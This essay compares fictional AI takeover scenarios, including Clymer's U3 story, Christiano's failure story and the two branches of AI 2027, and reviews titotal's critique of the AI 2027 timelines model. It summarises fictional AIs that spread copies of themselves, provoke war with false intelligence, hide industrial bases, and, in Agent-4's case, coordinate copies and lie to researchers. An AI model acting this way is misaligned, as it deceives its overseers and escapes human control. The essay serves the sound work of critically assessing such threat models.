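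Clymer's ending gives critics much more detail to question. His AI, U3, spreads copies of itself to rival countries and to networks that nobody controls. After provoking a war with false intelligence, it uses hidden industrial bases and human collaborators to outgrow what is left of the world's governments. An intelligence analyst could ask why neither side checked the evidence for war against another source. A satellite image analyst could ask how the bases stayed hidden while using electricity and receiving deliveries.

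The same experts would have trouble criticising Christiano's ending because it gives no locations, opponents or length of time, so they would have to invent most of the events first. They could still ask whether machines can destroy sensors faster than anyone notices, or what an army does when its screens show good news but its soldiers can see otherwise.

Finding a hole in Clymer's plan wouldn't settle whether an AI could take over, because U3 might have another plan. Suppose a plan has five steps and each has a 70% chance of working. The whole plan has a chance of

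0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. If U3 could try five such plans, one after another, the chance that at least one would work is about 60%. This assumes that people learn nothing from the failures. If the first failure led them to shut U3 down, the figure would stay at 17%. A reader can go through Clymer's steps and ask which failures would give U3 away. In Christiano's ending, nobody knows what a failed attempt would look like.

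Authors can learn from writing a full ending. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out a possibility sometimes makes it seem more plausible and sometimes reveals plot holes that the author can't fix. But such an ending can put readers off. Collier found parts of the second half of *AI 2027* intuitively implausible and said parts of it felt like science fiction to her.

### The two branches of *AI 2027*

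*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, when the Oversight Committee decides what to do about Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model in one branch and 6–4 to slow down in the other, with two of the ten members voting differently.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. In the slowdown branch, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies about their past work and get contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build a weaker model whose reasoning people can read.

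The race ending describes what the team thought would happen. The team also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so it later added the slowdown ending, which describes the most likely way for people to stay in control.

In both branches of *AI 2027*, AIs in government manage the loss of jobs so well in 2028 that "people are happy to be replaced". The United States and China also make peace and agree to install a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. An ordinary citizen would have trouble telling the branches apart until 2030, when the AI kills nearly everyone in one of them. *AI 2027* can show that good news can be misleading by putting the same good news in both branches, whereas Christiano needed a narrator with impossible knowledge to explain it.

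The split also helps readers say where they disagree with the scenario. The team invited them to write their own branches, starting wherever they thought it first went wrong. A reader who accepts everything up to the vote can start there, while one who doubts that Agent-4 would scheme has to start earlier.

Two choices and two outcomes make four possible stories, but AI 2027 includes only two. It omits the one where the committee slows down and people lose control anyway, and the one where the committee races ahead and people keep control by luck. If slowing down raised the chance of keeping control from 20% to 50%, it would be well worth doing but would still fail half the time. Readers may conclude from the two branches that the committee's vote alone determines the outcome. The slowdown branch does contain a warning against this. When OpenBrain builds a superintelligent model in April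 2028, the safety team knows it won't get a second chance, and some members beg for more time.

There is little evidence about how readers took the two endings. In a discussion under *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, Gyges wrote that people broadly received the scenario as a recommendation, whether or not its authors meant it as one. This is one critic's impression, but when nearly everyone dies in one ending and lives well in the other, readers could easily take the second as advice. The AI 2027 team said it didn't endorse many of the choices in either branch, though it thought slowing down was better than racing.

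The hopeful branch would be a strange plan to follow. In it, the president chooses a strategy towards China called "We win, they lose", and a committee of officials and technology executives ends up in charge of the most powerful AI in the world. The vote to slow down would have looked less like a solution if the story had included an ending in which the committee slowed down and still failed.

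## Prefaces, disclaimers and technical notes

Most failure stories include material outside the plot that explains how readers should take them. Christiano wrote two short notes, while *AI 2027* has footnotes, fold-out boxes, a panel of figures and five research supplements.

### Christiano's percentiles

In his opening note to *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano put alignment, society and the outcome at around the 10th to 20th percentile. This implies a 10% to 20% chance that alignment would be at least as hard as in the story, and a similar chance that society would be at least as competent. Readers can learn from the note which assumptions he moved away from his expectations, and in which direction. They would probably otherwise take the story for his best guess.

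The percentiles don't give the probability of the story. If hard alignment and a competent society were independent and each had a 15% chance, the chance of both would be

0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. They may not be independent, since a visibly hard problem might frighten governments into competence. The outcome can't go in as a third factor, because it depends largely on the other two. And the 2% would cover every future with those two features, including many in which things turn out well.

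In his closing note, Christiano listed ways to vary the story and what each would change. He thought it hardly mattered how much the AI systems relied on planning, but that a slower takeoff would matter a great deal because it would give people time to solve the problems. If the systems had hidden goals, failure would usually come earlier, and better sensors would do less to prevent it. He also named people, some of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, who would probably find this failure very implausible. Christiano only summarized how the altered plots would go, whereas Critch's marked-up rewrites show similar variations in full.

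### "Not a prediction"

Clymer says that his story is not a prediction, so its dates are not his forecast. The disclaimer doesn't indicate whether he thinks the chance of such a takeover is one in ten or one in ten thousand. It also means that the story can't be counted as a failed forecast, although its two years are nearly over without an AI takeover.

The *AI 2027* team wrote in its foreword that its goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation." It added in a footnote that it wasn't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events would not happen. Because the team aimed to predict accurately, it can turn out to be wrong about its main events, unlike Clymer.

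Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote what it thought most likely for the most important points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, but filled in many details that it knew were unlikely. The foreword doesn't identify which events belong to which group, and it is unclear where one of the biggest belongs, the AIs' killing of nearly everyone in the race ending. Lifland thought it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, since it would give up little by keeping them alive. He recalled that many on the team were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. The team could have said, in a sentence like Christiano's note, that it was less sure of the deaths than of the loss of control.

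The second ending served partly as a disclaimer. Lifland said the team had worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

### Links, footnotes and boxes

Gwern's story has many links, many of them to real research. A reader who doubts that a model could do something Clippy does can open the link and see what an existing system has done. But each link supports only one step, and a reader who finds twenty good ones may feel that Gwern has documented the whole catastrophe.

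Footnotes can make claims more precisely than the main text. The main text for mid-2025 describes AI agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which would be hard to grade as a forecast. A footnote predicts a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, which the team later marked as too high.

Other notes define terms. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI than without it, which means, according to a box, that it does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. In the box's other example, AI makes research 100 times faster, so if ordinary research would have reached its limits after five years, research with this AI would reach them after about 18 days. A huge multiplier may therefore mean a short burst of progress and then a plateau.

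The boxes only help readers who open them. Gyges took the 50% figure to be OpenBrain's advantage over its competitors and based an objection on that reading. When a LessWrong user quoted the box, Gyges apologised for missing the detail despite having tried to read closely.

The panel's figures let readers check the story for consistency, which a general claim that America was far ahead would not. For 2026, the panel lists OpenBrain's revenue as $35 billion and its computing costs as $40 billion, so the company must have another source of money to cover the loss. It also lists the power used by AI as 38 gigawatts worldwide and 33 in the United States. Elsewhere, the story says China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. If China uses a similar share of the electricity, that is 4.6 gigawatts, which leaves less than half a gigawatt for all other countries combined.

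A footnote can also make a guess look like somebody else's finding when the cited source doesn't support the claim. Davies, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, argued that the AI 2027 team repeatedly cited reports that contain no evidence for its predictions.

### What titotal found in the timelines model

The most thorough check of the supplements came from a computational physicist with the username titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examines the equations and code of the supplement that forecasts when AI companies will have a superhuman coder.

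The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in AI's "time horizon", the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI can complete 80% of the time. In a version that received about 45% of the weight, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take

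4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the curve reaches infinity in under four years. The 15 minutes don't appear in the calculation. On the same curve, an AI that started with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 44 months to get to 15 minutes and then reach infinity a month later. A Reddit user who tried this starting value in the team's code found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

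The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. At 5%, the curve would take 90 months to reach infinity, and at 15% only 30. The team used exactly 10% in every simulation and gave little explanation for it.

titotal found other problems:

- **An unused curve.** The write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the code contained no RE-Bench data. The forecasters had entered their own estimates of when AI would reach a top score.
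- **An impossible past.** When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI tools had slowed research down in 2022.
- **A graph from nowhere.** A box in the scenario showed AI's time horizon rising along a smooth curve, which the model had not produced. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier, while the model used 10%.

titotal also drew six curves that could arguably fit the past data. Depending on the curve, a superhuman coder would arrive within a year, in ten years or never.

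### The team's reply

The team commented at once and published a long answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025. There they argued that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on the AI's capability, not on the date. By that rule, the AI with a 15-nanosecond time horizon would need almost 17 years for its first doubling and more than 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

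This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't justify the 10%. The team conceded that its reasoning had been underdeveloped. Lifland later estimated how hard the various doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. They suggested that the curve rose too fast at short time horizons compared with long ones. But the team still thought this general kind of curve was right and deserved more weight than they had given it. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition.

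The impossible past came from a bug. AI was supposed to make research about 1.9 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.1 times as fast. Correcting this alone moved the median date by nine months. The team also fixed problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised and a few it had found itself. According to the *Response*, the changes together moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

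On RE-Bench, the team pointed out that the write-up had listed a separate estimate for each forecaster, which wouldn't make sense if the fitted curve had supplied the date. The team agreed that the passage was unclear and reworded it. titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left the estimates out.

The graph was harder to defend, because readers could not have traced its original curve to any source. Lifland had meant to replace the curve with real output from the model but ran out of time. The team later discovered that another bug had kept the curve from following the 15% rule in its own caption. Alexander and Kokotajlo had meanwhile presented new test results near the curve as support for their forecast, though Kokotajlo warned that it was much too early to be sure. The team apologised and published a revised graph. It also said, perhaps correctly, that the mistake had weakened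 its case, because the real model predicted slower progress in 2025 and the new results would have looked even more impressive beside it.

### Whether the technical notes were for show

titotal suspected that the scenario had spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that seemed rigorous. The team answered that it had never claimed the certainty of physics, and that its front page described the scenario only as "informed by" trends, exercises and expert feedback.

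Some evidence supports titotal's suspicion. Lifland estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team had sent the write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts, but he thought almost none of them had read it, and nobody raised the problems titotal found. A reader who knew that more than 100 people had given feedback on *AI 2027* could easily have assumed that many of them had read the write-up. Lifland also recalled that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously.

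The model also fails the substitution test, because its median moved by more than two years and nothing in the story changed. A commenter on titotal's post reported that most people they had spoken to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the model had not generated the story. Someone else, who had worked on the project, wondered whether it would have been better without the supplements. Kokotajlo objected that the supplements had mattered. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible, and that he moved his own median to 2028 partly because of the modelling.

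The AI 2027 team published its code and offered money to people who found mistakes, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to look rigorous. Because the code was public, a stranger could find an error that shifted the forecast by nine months. Christiano gave no calculation for his guess of 3 to 30 years, so nobody could find an error like that in it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong post, accepted much of titotal's technical criticism but disputed the broader conclusion that people shouldn't rely on such models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

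The team argued in its defence that people have to guess anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on what AI will do over the next few decades, even if they never think about it. A rough model at least shows which guesses matter most, such as the 10%. But readers have to examine the model to learn this, and those who only notice that the story comes with code and graphs may trust it more without having checked anything.

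### Whether readers notice disclaimers

The timelines forecast had no prominent disclaimer at first. When critics asked for one, Lifland hesitated because he feared it might convince people outside the LessWrong community that the forecast was useless, though he considered it quite informative. He admitted this might be a rationalisation, and that he had been frustrated with other forecasters for the same omission. The team eventually added a statement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. His hesitation suggests that authors who want people to act on a story have a reason to keep their disclaimers mild.

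Even clear labels don't always prevent misreadings. The team explained in its first footnote that 2027 wasn't its median, and had to repeat this in the foreword seven months later. The front-page graphs for its next model used Lifland's settings and had his name beside them, but journalists attributed the forecast to Kokotajlo. The team then decided to display Kokotajlo's instead. This fits the experiments in which telling readers that a story was fiction did little to change its effect on their beliefs.

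Some readers notice the disclaimers. Two days after *AI 2027* came out, a blogger wrote that its authors had tried to make very clear that the scenario was not a recommendation. The blogger then described it as what its authors considered the most likely chain of events, without mentioning that even the most likely chain could be very improbable.

More people read a title than a footnote. A member of the *AI 2027* team was reluctant to rename the scenario but conceded that it might be necessary. AI Futures Project explained that it called its next scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* because it was a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) made the distinction the team wanted, calling the new scenario a "prescription" and the earlier one a report "predicting dire outcomes". However, few people would mistake a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 for a forecast, whatever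 its title.

### Two readings of an interview with the vice president

Gyges thought people had taken *AI 2027* as a recommendation despite the disclaimer, and cited Vance's uncertain answer about a pause as an example. Vance had told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat he worried that if China didn't pause too, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Gyges concluded that if the team had wanted officials like Vance to take a pause seriously, it had failed completely. Gyges thought only readers who already cared a great deal about AI safety would think safety was the main point.

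The LessWrong user who found the answer encouraging thought that getting a vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable was a remarkable success for one piece of writing, given how preoccupied officials already were with China. The user also thought it reasonable to ask whether China would pause too. Gyges replied that when officials have to choose between pausing and beating China, they never choose the pause. Someone who wanted to turn them against regulation would present exactly that choice.

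The interview can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how Vance would have answered if he hadn't read the scenario. Douthat brought up the pause, so Vance's willingness to discuss it is weak evidence that the scenario gave him the idea. His worry about China is equally weak evidence for Gyges, because many officials who had never read the scenario shared that worry.

*AI 2027* includes one answer to his question. In the slowdown ending, the United States slows down, China doesn't, and the Americans still end up ahead. Vance didn't mention this in his reply, perhaps because he found it unconvincing or because the race had made a stronger impression on him.
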